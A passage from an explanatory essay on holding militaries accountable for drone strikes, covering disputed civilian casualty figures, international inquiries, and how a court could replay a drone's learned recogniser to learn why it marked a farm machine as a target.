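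Without access to records, outsiders can do little more than doubt official figures. *Military drones in Europe* (Dorsey and Amaral, 2021) gives the example of the British defence ministry, which reported one civilian death from air strikes that killed or injured 4,315 fighters of the Islamic State group between 2014 and 2019. It notes that independent organisations struggle to check such claims because they often cannot visit the site and must rely on news reports. A government can also remove a duty to publish, as President Trump did in 2019 when he revoked by executive order a requirement to report civilian deaths from certain American strikes outside active war zones. A duty set by statute would be harder to remove.

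International inquiries have the least power over an unwilling state. The UN commission could investigate Kherson largely because much of the evidence was already public. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, the opinion piece *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (Help Net Security, 2026) called for international agreements to authorise investigations of such incidents and provide the forensic expertise. A state that refused to join would not have to open its files, though its refusal might help other states justify sanctions.

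To review a strike by a drone with a learned recogniser, an outside body needs to have the software rerun as well as read the documents. With only the video and the log, a court could rebuild the timeline of the farm machine strike and see that the score fell. To find out why, it would also need the recogniser, the recorded frames and engineers able to run the recogniser on them. A ministry worried about its secrets could let court-appointed experts with security clearance do the replay on military premises and report the results. If it refuses even that, the court has to take the ministry's word for why the software marked the machine.
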